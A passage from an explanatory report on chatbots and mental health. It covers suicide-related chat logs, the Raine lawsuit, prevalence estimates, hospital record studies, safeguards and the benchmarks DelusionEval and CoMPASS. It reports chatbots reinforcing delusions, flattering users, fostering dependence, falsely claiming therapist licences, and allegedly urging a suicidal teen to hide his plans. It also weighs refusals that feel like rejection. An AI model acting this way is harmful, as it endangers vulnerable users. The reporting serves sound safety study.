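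These rates are uncertain. Only three of the 19 users sent five or more suicidal messages, so the table largely describes a few people's conversations. The researchers confirmed by hand that all 69 messages were suicidal, but relied on the program to label the replies. In the accuracy check, most human raters agreed with the program on only three of the ten messages it had labelled as facilitating self-harm, so the true rate of facilitation could be well below 9.9%. The middle figure is still worrying, since it means that the chatbot neither discouraged self-harm nor pointed to help in over 40% of cases.

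Many of the users were in crisis repeatedly, which Moore's team takes as a sign that giving out a helpline number doesn't work for everyone. They suggest that trained crisis responders could review flagged chats and join the conversation.

### The Raine case and later lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it about suicide, and that it gave him information about methods and offered to help him write a suicide note. They also allege that ChatGPT told him his brother had only met the side of him that he let people see, whereas it had seen everything. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where his family would find it, so that someone would stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to leave it.

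According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did, and OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 messages for self-harm. If this is accurate, the system could detect the danger, but no one stepped in as a result.

On the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. This matters because suicidal users may talk to a chatbot for months. In court that November, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal before he used it, and that he had broken the terms of use.

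Both sides' numbers could be right, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still, on another night, tell a boy to keep his plans from his family. The 1,275 mentions of suicide presumably include some of the messages that urged him to get help, so that total doesn't show how often ChatGPT did harm. The most important evidence is what ChatGPT wrote when he was deciding whether to tell someone, which neither side's totals show.

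Families have continued to sue. In June 2026 a Canadian mother alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter to kill herself, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). In October Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old and two over harm to users' mental health.

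The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes what may be the same boy's case, one of 33 coordinated lawsuits. His father alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led to the boy's death. This has not been proven. If it is true, the harm came from a subject that teenagers have always discussed and that no sensible filter would block outright.

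### Chatbots as therapists

Some chatbots present themselves as professionals. Anyone who can write a chatbot's persona can make it a psychologist, and a model told to play a psychologist will tend to say it is qualified because a psychologist would. In 2025, 404 Media reported that therapist characters on Instagram claimed to be licensed and made up licence numbers.

A chatbot persona that falsely claims to be a doctor or therapist is more likely to reinforce a user's delusions. The man with the theory of gravity might dismiss praise from a cartoon character, but he would give much more weight to a doctor's opinion that he isn't manic. The persona also lacks a real therapist's training in questioning a client's beliefs without driving the client away, and it can't call for help in an emergency.

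A chatbot can act as a psychiatrist without claiming to be one, as ChatGPT did when Shah and Morrin's patient followed its advice on olanzapine. Many young people could get such advice. Aquilina cites a survey of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 in which a quarter had used chatbots for mental health support.

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevent LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers as the chat-log study, tested chatbots as therapists. It found that models sometimes encouraged delusional thinking, which a good therapist would not do, and that newer and larger models did so too.

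### Evidence that chatbots have helped

Chatbots have probably also kept some people alive. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which 3%, or about 30 people, credited the app with preventing their suicide. It would be wrong to dismiss their accounts, since getting through one bad night can be decisive.

The survey can't show how many of the 30 would have survived without the chatbot. It also can't include anyone who died after a chatbot pushed them towards suicide, so it is bound to make chatbots look safer than they are. Lawsuits have the opposite bias, because they leave out people whom a chatbot kept from suicide.

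Better evidence comes from a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built for therapy. In 2025 they reported results for 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. After four weeks, those who could use Therabot had improved more than those on a waiting list. The trial measured symptoms and was far too small to detect an effect on suicide. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in, a protection that people confiding in ChatGPT or a Character.AI "psychologist" usually don't have.

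## How common serious harm is and whether chatbots cause it

To work out how common serious harm is, researchers need to know how many people have been harmed and how many could have been. So far they have only rough counts of both.

### What companies and hospitals have counted

The largest count is in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that, among ChatGPT users in a given week, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group.

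Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applied these percentages to ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, which gives about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The same percentages would give about 630,000 and 1.35 million people, but the percentages may well have changed.

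OpenAI's weekly figure of 1.2 million people talking about suicide can't simply be turned into a yearly one. The yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they are the same people every week, to over 62 million, if they are different people each week. OpenAI's estimates don't narrow that range. They also include people in trouble regardless of whether ChatGPT made the trouble worse, eased it or had no effect.

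Anthropic, which makes Claude, has counted conversations rather than users. In *Who's in Charge*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for replies that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations during one week of December 2025. The rates were 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude*. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In one example, a user asks whether their partner is manipulative and Claude agrees without asking for more detail. The partner may really be manipulative, so the tool measures the risk of harm rather than actual harm.

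The best-known hospital count comes from Denmark, where Sidse Godske Olsen and two colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, they looked through more than ten million notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes and judged that a chatbot might have harmed 38 of the patients. Of these, eleven had worse delusions, six had worse suicidal thoughts or had asked about ways to injure themselves, and five had used a chatbot to count calories obsessively. Another 32 patients had used one in ways that seemed helpful, such as learning about their symptoms.

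| Sign or harm | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users in a given week | 0.07% |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | ChatGPT users in a given week | 0.15% |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 1.5 million Claude conversations | 0.08% |
| Possible harm from a chatbot | Nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients | 0.07% |

Three of these shares are almost the same only by coincidence. Anthropic counts conversations and OpenAI counts users, so someone who starts fifty conversations in a week would count fifty times in Anthropic's figure but once in OpenAI's. The Danish figure covers patients who were already ill, many of whom may never have used a chatbot.

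The Danish figure probably understates the rate of suspected harm. Doctors in the region don't routinely ask about chatbots, and the search would have missed a patient whose notes mentioned only Replika. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the work, calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg". But some of the 38 patients might have got worse without a chatbot. The figures also don't show that chatbots harm 30% of the patients who use them (38 of 126), because doctors have more reason to record a disturbing conversation than an unremarkable one.

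National surveys have better samples but mostly measure use. Moore and colleagues cite one that found 24% of American adults had used chatbots for mental health, and *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* gives a range of roughly 25% to 50% across British, German and American samples. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) asked young Americans how often they sought mental health advice from chatbots, how helpful they found it and whether they told anyone. Such surveys are also likely to miss people in hospital.

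None of these counts covers harm from sexual or abusive role-play, and the Replika reviews can't supply a rate for unwanted advances either.

### How automated counts go wrong

Companies can't have people read hundreds of millions of conversations, so they use software to flag the worrying ones. OpenAI acknowledges that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

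Suppose 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis, and the software detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. It would correctly flag 630 people and wrongly flag 999. Fewer than four in ten flags would be correct, and the measured rate would be 0.16% instead of the true 0.07%. OpenAI may have corrected for this, but it gives no margin of error for its estimates.

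Moore's team measured such errors by reading every message that their program had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal flags (85%) but only 82 of the 133 violent ones (62%). Without this check, they would have overstated the number of violent messages by more than half. These false alarms occurred even though the team had accepted only messages that the program scored at least nine out of ten. Such a strict threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. Because the team checked only flagged messages, they could have missed a user who wrote about suicide in euphemisms.

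Role-play was particularly difficult, and the team revised the program's instructions several times to get it to distinguish a character's threats from a user's own. The logs came from 19 people who had been in serious trouble. Ordinary users presumably write far fewer suicidal messages, so a larger share of the program's flags would be wrong in their logs.

The definition used can change an estimate even more than errors do. epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) describes an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. The share about mental health was 0.21% when the researchers counted only conversations in which a real person sought help with a psychological problem, and 4.90% when they counted any conversation with mental health content, including content about somebody else.

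The second figure, 4.90%, may consist mostly of false alarms. In a check against 370 conversations that people had labelled, the software wrongly flagged about 5% of those that weren't about mental health. The same error rate across the whole collection would produce about 30,000 false alarms, roughly as many conversations as the 4.90% represents. The error rate must have been far lower under the strict definition, which matched only about 1,300 conversations.

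Human judgement isn't a perfect standard either. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were acceptable, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

### How many users would die anyway

About 9 people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users were typical and the chatbot had no effect on them, the expected number of suicides among 800 million users would be

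$$800{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{9}{100{,}000} = 72{,}000 \text{ a year}$$

If ChatGPT's 900 million users died by suicide at a typical rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, there would be 81,000 suicides among them each year, or about 1,560 a week. ChatGPT's users aren't typical, and suicide rates vary by age, sex and country, but the annual number would be in the tens of thousands under any plausible assumption.

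Many of these people will have talked to ChatGPT shortly before they died, and some will have talked to it about suicide. Dozens of such final conversations are therefore to be expected even if ChatGPT prevented more suicides than it caused. The lawsuits can't show that its users die more often than other people.

National suicide statistics can't show that ChatGPT is safe. If it raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, about 810 more of them would die each year. National suicide rates often change by more than that from one year to the next for other reasons, so nobody would notice the extra deaths in the statistics. An equally large benefit would be just as hard to see.

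The same arithmetic makes individual deaths hard to predict. Even if all of the roughly 1,560 users who die in a week were among the 1.35 million with signs of suicidal planning, only about one in 870 of that group would die that week.

### What one case can prove

A single case can still be strong evidence that a chatbot contributed to a particular death. In a hypothetical transcript, a man writes one evening that he is going to tell his sister he is suicidal, the chatbot argues against it for an hour, and he writes that he has changed his mind. He dies the next morning without having called her. He might have lost his nerve anyway, and his sister might not have been able to help. But the chatbot's influence is a much better explanation for his decision than coincidence, regardless of how many other users died that year. The allegation in the Raine lawsuit that ChatGPT urged the boy not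 to leave a sign for his family is of this kind, which is why the full conversation matters so much.

The transcript is almost no evidence of how common serious harm is. The same chatbot might have persuaded ten other people to call a relative for support that evening, and their families would have had no reason to sue.

It is also possible to know that something caused deaths in a group without knowing which ones. If 120 people died in one group and only 100 in an otherwise identical group, about 20 of the deaths would probably be due to whatever differed between the groups, but nobody might be able to tell which 20. A court needs evidence about a particular person, while a health authority needs evidence about the whole population, so it is a mistake to dismiss a lawsuit because harm is rare, or to infer an epidemic from a lawsuit.

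### If the illness came first

Most psychiatrists who doubt that chatbots cause psychosis suspect that the illness came first. In an article from UCSF (2026), the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma mentions a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom of the mania rather than a cause, and heavy chatbot use could likewise be a symptom of illness. Sarma also thinks chatbots might trigger psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, or make it start sooner or become more severe in people who would have become ill anyway.

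*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, a search of records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026, found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. The researchers rated 28 of them as having "AI psychosis". Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, so a simple keyword count would have been misleading.

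The raters decided that in 18 of the 28 patients with "AI psychosis", the chatbot had mainly amplified an existing condition. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a significantly higher share than among the other patients, which might suggest that chatbots had set off the illness. But at least seven of those 17 must also have been among the 18. The raters evidently thought that these people had been getting ill before the chatbot made it worse, although no doctor had yet diagnosed them with psychosis.

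Most of the 28 cases also date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a particularly sycophantic model. This is weak evidence for the theory that sycophancy reinforces delusions, because the study covers more months after the release than before it, and in that time ChatGPT gained many users and doctors heard more about the problem. Østergaard thinks greater awareness among staff explains part of the similar rise in Denmark.

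Even if the illness came first, a chatbot can do serious harm by making it worse. For example, it might encourage a person's mild delusion until they end up in hospital.

### If lonely or distressed people choose chatbots

Selection bias is a bigger problem for research on dependence and low mood than for research on psychosis, because loneliness and distress can lead people to talk to a chatbot in the first place.

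Researchers usually test such an explanation by looking at dose, since a harmful drug should do more harm in larger amounts. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* cites surveys in which heavier chatbot use was associated with worse mental health. But chatbot users, unlike most patients taking a drug, choose their own dose, so poor mental health could also cause heavier use. Mania, for example, leaves people sleeping three hours a night and eager to talk, so they have the time and desire to send hundreds of messages. The companionship trials avoided this problem but tested only small amounts of use.

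Comparing each person with themselves over time would be more informative. If a user's sleep and mood get worse in the weeks after heavy use but not in the weeks before, loneliness that was there all along can't explain the change.

### If publicity selects the worst cases

*Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences to The New York Times. Most of what they described was negative. This is good evidence that the problem is appearing in many clinics, but it can't be used to estimate a rate, because journalists and lawyers look for extreme cases and doctors with a disturbing story are more likely to talk to a reporter.

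The Danish and Vanderbilt studies used notes that doctors wrote for ordinary medical reasons, so they largely dispel the suspicion that the media invented the problem. Transcripts are also useful evidence, because publicity affects which conversations become famous but not what the chatbot wrote in them. A complete transcript can also show whether the user or the chatbot first suggested an idea, and whether the chatbot talked the user out of any doubts.

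### Whether people recover when they stop

When doctors suspect that a drug is causing a symptom, they often stop the drug and see whether the symptom goes away. If it comes back when the patient restarts the drug, the drug is much more likely to be the cause. This would be an excellent way to test whether chatbots cause harm, but almost nobody has been able to do it cleanly.

People in a psychotic crisis tend to stop using the chatbot around the time they enter hospital, start medication and begin to sleep again. The man whom Shah and Morrin treated also stopped taking recreational drugs, so his recovery doesn't show how much giving up ChatGPT helped. The relapse of the woman treated at UCSF is just as hard to interpret. Researchers could learn more from people who stop using a chatbot for an unrelated reason, such as a long outage or a broken phone.

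Together, the case reports and hospital records are fairly good evidence that chatbots make some existing delusions worse, but still weak evidence that they cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. A researcher who defined several of the categories in this debate says in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that chatbots certainly could cause psychosis in such people, but that this is very hard to prove, especially from media reports. However, *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that the evidence can't establish that chatbots cause psychosis or even make it worse.

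Controlled research has not proved that chatbots cause serious psychological harm, but requiring such proof seems too strict when advising patients. Østergaard accepts that his study doesn't prove causation, but he advises people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be careful with chatbots. Following this advice would do little harm if he turns out to be wrong.

### A study that could settle it

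Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. This could show whether symptoms or heavy use came first. But a study of patients can't show how many people had similar conversations and stayed well.

Testing whether chatbots cause serious harm would require a company to take part. Nobody could ethically assign people to a chatbot expected to harm them, but a company with a new version it believes is safer could choose at random which users get it first. Independent researchers would publish their plan in advance, then use health records to compare suicides, hospital admissions and new diagnoses between those users and the rest.

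Researchers have to measure outcomes using data from outside the chats. If a new version of a chatbot were so cold that suicidal users stopped confiding in it, the number of suicidal messages would fall, and the company could report an improvement even though its users were no safer.

The study would also need nearly five million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 20% difference in suicides over a year. If the company delayed the new version for only four weeks, the study would need about 13 times as many people. A smaller study could detect a difference in hospital admissions for psychosis or self-harm, which are more common than suicides. These studies would only compare two versions of a chatbot. To test the effect of chatbot use itself, researchers could randomly offer some heavy users help to cut down and follow everyone who was eligible.

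The company would have to supply the dates and lengths of each participant's conversations, the model version, and whether the software carried over memories from earlier chats. Researchers would also need every safety flag with its score, the system's response to each, and a random sample of unflagged conversations to estimate how many cases the system missed. Moore's team asks companies to use secure repositories to share borderline cases as well as confirmed harm, because borderline cases could reveal early warning signs.

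Some of this information may not exist yet. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages it was supposed to review, so there may be few reliable human judgements to check the software against. Privacy is a harder obstacle, since people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a doctor. Participants would have to consent, and a separate body could match their accounts to their health records so that neither the company nor the researchers held both with names attached. OpenAI has worked with outside researchers before, and *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes its project with MIT, but that project didn't track users through their medical records.

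## Safeguards and how they are tested

Companies have added safeguards without waiting for proof that chatbots cause serious harm, and some laws now require safeguards. Researchers have begun to test how chatbots behave over whole conversations, though these tests cover delusions and emotional attachment much better than sexual or abusive role-play.

### Filters and limits on personas

Message filters work well when a message's own words are harmful, as in sexual content about a child, but they miss harm that depends on earlier messages. Even correctly blocking a message may achieve little, as in ParentsTogether Action's tests, where characters continued the romance after a filter had stopped a sexual message. A company could instead end the scene after the filter blocks a few messages.

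Limits on personas apply before anyone starts chatting. The company checks the name and description that a user has written and refuses to publish, for example, a persona that depicts a sexualised child. One refusal can prevent thousands of harmful chats, but the company has to notice the persona first. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) describes a Character.AI persona modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that had been used in more than 3,000 conversations by the time journalists found it. The persona kept flirting with an adult reporter after she told it she was a child. Character.AI later removed it.

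A character's description can also look harmless when the chats are not. Daniel, the jealous musician, would be unremarkable in a novel. Platforms might do better to restrict particular instructions, such as the one never to break character, which a story doesn't need and which makes any later safety instruction less likely to work.

### Age assurance and parental alerts

Age assurance is meant to detect children so that a company can keep them out or give them a stricter version of the chatbot. The simplest method is to ask users for their date of birth, which a child can make up. Companies can also estimate age from a user's face or from how they use the app, or check an identity document.

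A company that estimates users' ages has to choose between letting in more minors and turning away more adults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system's estimates vary around a person's true age with a standard deviation of two years, and that it admits anyone it estimates to be at least 18. About 31% of people who have just turned 17 would get in. Raising the cut-off to 21 would reduce that to about 2%, but the system would turn away 69% of people who have just turned 20. Those adults would have to show a document proving their age to an app they may use for sexual chat, and many would rather not.

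Character.AI made the most drastic change when it ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. Nolan reports that the company first limited them to two hours a day, then reduced the limit over the following weeks, and introduced an age-assurance system. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many minors stopped using companion chatbots, lied about their age or switched to another service. Meetali Jain, who represents families suing the company, called the ban a good first step but complained that adults still had the features that make people dependent. For sexual role-play, a ban is still easier to defend than safeguards that rely on the child wanting to stop.

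Other companies have kept their teenage users. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announces principles for how ChatGPT should treat 13- to 17-year-olds, but these help only if the company can tell who is that age. Meta lets parents block its AI characters and read summaries of what their teenagers discuss with AI.

Parental alerts notify a parent when software detects a danger such as self-harm. The parent can then help in person, which a chatbot cannot do. But alerts cover only the accounts a parent has linked, and they could endanger a child whose parent is the source of the harm. A teenager who expects an alert may also stop confiding in the chatbot and not confide in anyone else.

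### Stop signals, reminders and breaks

An adult role-playing a dark scene needs a stop signal that works from outside the story. The user would press a button or type an agreed word, and ordinary software, not the language model, would detect it. The software would then end the scene, remove the persona from the text the model continues, and keep the scene out of the chatbot's memory. The chatbot would next reply as a plain assistant and ask whether the user is all right.

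A safe word would prevent much of the role-play that continues after a user withdraws consent, without interrupting people who type "stop" in character. It would not help users who freeze or forget the word, so the system would still have to look for plain statements of distress. A tester could easily check the safeguard by starting a violent scene, withdrawing consent at a fixed point and counting the replies until the scene ends. No published benchmark appears to do this.

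Reminders that the user is talking to a machine can correct the false belief that a person is involved. They could help a child whose chatbot character insists it is human, or a frightened Replika user who thinks an employee is watching. They do little for the many users who are attached to a chatbot they know is artificial, and they would not help a man who accepts that he is talking to a machine but believes it has become conscious.

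Break prompts appear after a certain time or number of messages, and users can usually dismiss them, as someone in a manic episode who sees no need to sleep probably would. Even if the user gets a full night's sleep, the model receives the same history when the chat resumes the next morning. Starting a new chat after the break might help more, since a chatbot's own earlier messages seem to help keep a delusional spiral going.

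### Crisis referral and the problem of fiction

Crisis referral systems detect signs that a user may be suicidal, then show a helpline number or encourage the user to contact someone. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT recognises distress and guides people to help. The update, released on 3 October 2025, led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards.

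That is a large improvement, but it is relative to the earlier rate. If 10% of replies in such conversations fell short before, between 2% and 3.5% still would. The figure also covers only the replies, not what happened to the people who received them.

A suicidal character in a tragedy may trigger a helpline number that nobody needs, while a real crisis can go unnoticed because it looks like fiction. *DelusionEval* found a similar problem in the written reasoning of Qwen3.5, a Chinese model. The model often justified its replies as acceptable under safety policies on the grounds that the conversation was creative writing, metaphor or role-play. One chat about AI sentience came from someone who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot. In it, the model reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" it was alive through the user's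 love.

A user may believe parts of a conversation that has been classified as fiction. The chatbot could interrupt the story once to ask what the user believes. A user who doesn't want help may give a false answer, so other checks are still needed, but asking is better than assuming that everything in a story is pretend.

### Why protection weakens over a long conversation

A company's safety instructions stay the same length while the conversation grows. Instructions of 500 words make up a third of the total text when the conversation is 1,000 words long, but only about half a percent when it reaches 100,000 words. A model doesn't weigh text strictly by length, but thousands of words of the chatbot speaking as a lover give it a strong pattern to continue.

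The change can also be too gradual to trigger a refusal. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who expresses a little attachment, gets a warm reply and then goes slightly further. Each acceptance becomes the starting point for the next message, until the chatbot accepts a relationship it would have refused at the beginning.

*DelusionEval* measured the effect of conversation length. When researchers added 350 earlier messages to a conversation, the rate at which a chatbot failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Some of the original conversations were far longer than the test covered.

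The chatbot's own earlier bad replies only partly explained the effect of conversation length. After the researchers allowed for them, another 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and the rate of replies suggesting a personal bond by about 6. The chatbot also discouraged harm less often, by about 4 points. Length had no clear effect on how often it flattered users or helped with harm.

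### Replaying real conversations

The researchers built the test from 589 excerpts, averaging about 19 messages each, of conversations with 18 people who had reported harm. They give a new model the user's first message and score its reply. They then discard that reply, show the model the original conversation up to the user's next message, and score its new reply, so that every model is tested on the same conversation. GPT-5.1 does the scoring, and its judgements matched those of human raters about 78% of the time.

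| Source of the replies | Delusional replies | Replies suggesting a personal bond | Replies facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | Under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% | 7.1% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it did much better when the researchers tested it again. They had chosen the excerpts because the chatbot had behaved badly in them, so a second attempt was likely to look better. The test also left out the memory and company instructions that may have influenced the original replies. The fairest way to measure progress is therefore to compare GPT-4o's second attempt with GPT-5.4. There was still a large drop in delusional replies, from 50.3% to 15.6%.

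A model can avoid harmful replies and still fail to give helpful ones. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, gave delusional replies only 12.8% of the time, but it discouraged self-harm or violence in just 5.0% of the replies scored for this, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. Some of the scored replies may not have needed a warning, so GPT-5.4 didn't necessarily fail in the other 36.8%. But the gap between the two models is too wide for this to explain Qwen's score.

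### Simulated users

A replayed user can't respond to what the new model writes, so Singh and colleagues had a language model play the user in live conversations of up to 12 turns, each turn being one message and one reply. It played four characters: a student, a married fiction writer, a lawyer and a recently widowed retiree. Each character began with an ordinary request, such as help with homework.

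Researchers ran 800 conversations with eight models. In some, the user increasingly treated the chatbot as a person. In others, the user bonded with it or relied on it for decisions, and in others the user did all three. In a comparison group, the user did none of these. A language model scored each reply from 0, for maintaining a boundary, to 3, for actively reinforcing the attachment.

| Model | Average score |
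|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 |
| An older Grok Fast model | 0.99 |

These averages look mild because they include the ordinary conversations. When the user escalated in all three ways, both Grok models and Gemini 3 Flash scored above 1.5 by the twelfth turn, while both Claude models stayed below 0.5. In one conversation, Grok 4.1 Fast told a user to "come to me first", saying it was always available and quicker than asking other people.

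Claude Sonnet 4 played the user and did the main scoring, and the Claude models did best, so the scoring may have favoured them. GPT-5.2 scored the same conversations and ranked the models in almost the same order. The size of the gap between the best and worst models is much less certain than the ranking. The worst model's score was about seven times the best model's when Claude did the scoring but only 2.4 times when GPT-5.2 did, and the two judges reached different conclusions on 10 of the 24 main comparisons.

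Both tests came out in the second half of 2026 but cover models from that spring or earlier. Those models were general-purpose, not companion apps with their own personas, memories and subscription offers. The best tests of companion apps are still those in which adults posed as children, or GPT-4o posed as a user and said goodbye. Singh and colleagues left out minors and any abuse the chatbot starts. They suggest giving a chatbot an open turn to see what it introduces, which would be a good way to look for unwanted sexual advances.

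### What a simulated user cannot show

CoMPASS used a simulated user, which can't be hurt or comforted. It was instructed to keep escalating after a refusal and never to accept an insight from the chatbot. This helps test whether a chatbot gives in under pressure, but it can't show whether a kind refusal would have changed a real person's mind. A chatbot could get a low score whether it sends lonely people back to their friends or to a less careful competitor.

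A twelve-turn test is also a poor substitute for months of daily use. In a trial run of 36 turns, the older Grok model called the user "my beloved" and supported their choice to live entirely for it. This suggests that the shorter test understates the problem, although it was a single run.

Researchers can check whether their scores match what people perceive. Measurements from AnthroBench, an earlier test of humanlike behaviour that Singh and colleagues describe, were compared with a study of 1,101 people. CoMPASS, by contrast, used two judges, neither of them human. Linking scores to harm would be harder, because researchers would have to follow real users over time.

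### Training against sycophancy

Most safeguards have to detect a problem before they can act, but training against sycophancy changes how the model is likely to reply in any conversation. A company might, for example, reward replies that question a false belief and penalise those that flatter. Later training on users' ratings may make the model sycophantic again.

The tests suggest that companies have a good deal of control over how their models behave. In CoMPASS, large and small models from the same company scored much more like each other than like another company's models, and Singh and colleagues conclude that training choices probably matter more than size. Companies differ in other ways too, but there is no obvious technical reason why one could not do what another has done.

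Reducing one kind of agreement with users doesn't necessarily reduce others. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 endorsed or encouraged delusions about half as often as GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model, but was sycophantic about equally often, in roughly 21% of replies. For a user who is losing touch with reality, the drop in support for delusions matters more than the unchanged rate of sycophancy.

### OpenAI's rules on abuse and erotica

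OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public rulebook for its models, sets some limits that no user can lift, such as the ban on child abuse material. Its other rules are defaults that can be overridden. McGlynn and colleagues object to a clause telling the model not to engage in gratuitous abuse "unless explicitly instructed to do so", because a user could invoke the exception in role-play. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that a user's request to be roasted should generally take priority over the company's policy against abuse.

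OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including minimising harm and acting with care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). It is unconfirmed whether the new version keeps the exact clause that made an exception to the policy against abuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that users can still explicitly override the principles that OpenAI places at user level. If the policy against abuse is still one of these, users can override it whether or not the clause remains.

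The exception is defensible for an adult who wants a cruel villain or a rude joke, as long as permission is as easy to withdraw as to give.

Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 such rules and found gaps in consistency of up to 20%.

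OpenAI has loosened its written policy on erotica. Fortune (2025) reports that a February 2025 update allowed written erotica in appropriate contexts, as part of a move away from "AI paternalism". That October, chief executive Sam Altman announced erotica for verified adults, and Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* reports that the company was then planning an "adult mode" for early 2026. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI launched, delayed or dropped it. One person complained on OpenAI's user forum that the model still refused to write material the policy allowed.

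### What safeguards cost

Strict crisis detection produces many false alarms. Showing someone a helpline number unnecessarily is a small nuisance, but an unnecessary call to a parent or the police could be frightening and might put the user off asking for help again. Detection also requires a company to scan every user's conversations, including the most private ones, to find the few users in danger, and its staff may read some of them.

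A refusal can also feel like rejection. A person who has just admitted to wanting to die may take a flat "I can't help with that" as proof that nobody will listen. Across *DelusionEval*, models refused outright in 5.4% of replies, but the rate rose to 13.6% in excerpts chosen because the chatbot had validated feelings about self-harm. Some of the refusals in those excerpts may have been right.

A filter that blocks abusive scenes may also block a woman describing her assault, because she uses many of the same words. A company that can't tell adults from children and gives everyone the teenage version also restricts adults unnecessarily.

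Some people who are refused will go to a laxer site, which can cancel out the benefit of refusing them. Suppose a new rule halves the risk of harm for the 80 of every 100 users who stay, but the other 20 move to a site where their risk triples. If each user's original risk is one unit, the total is still 100, with 40 from the users who stayed and 60 from those who left. The company would nevertheless see harm fall by half among the users it kept.

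## Legal responsibility and regulation

A company has more reason to add safeguards if the law requires its competitors to add them too, or makes companies pay when a user is harmed. In the United States, families and state attorneys general have sued chatbot companies, and state legislatures have begun to impose specific duties on them.

### Speech or a defective product

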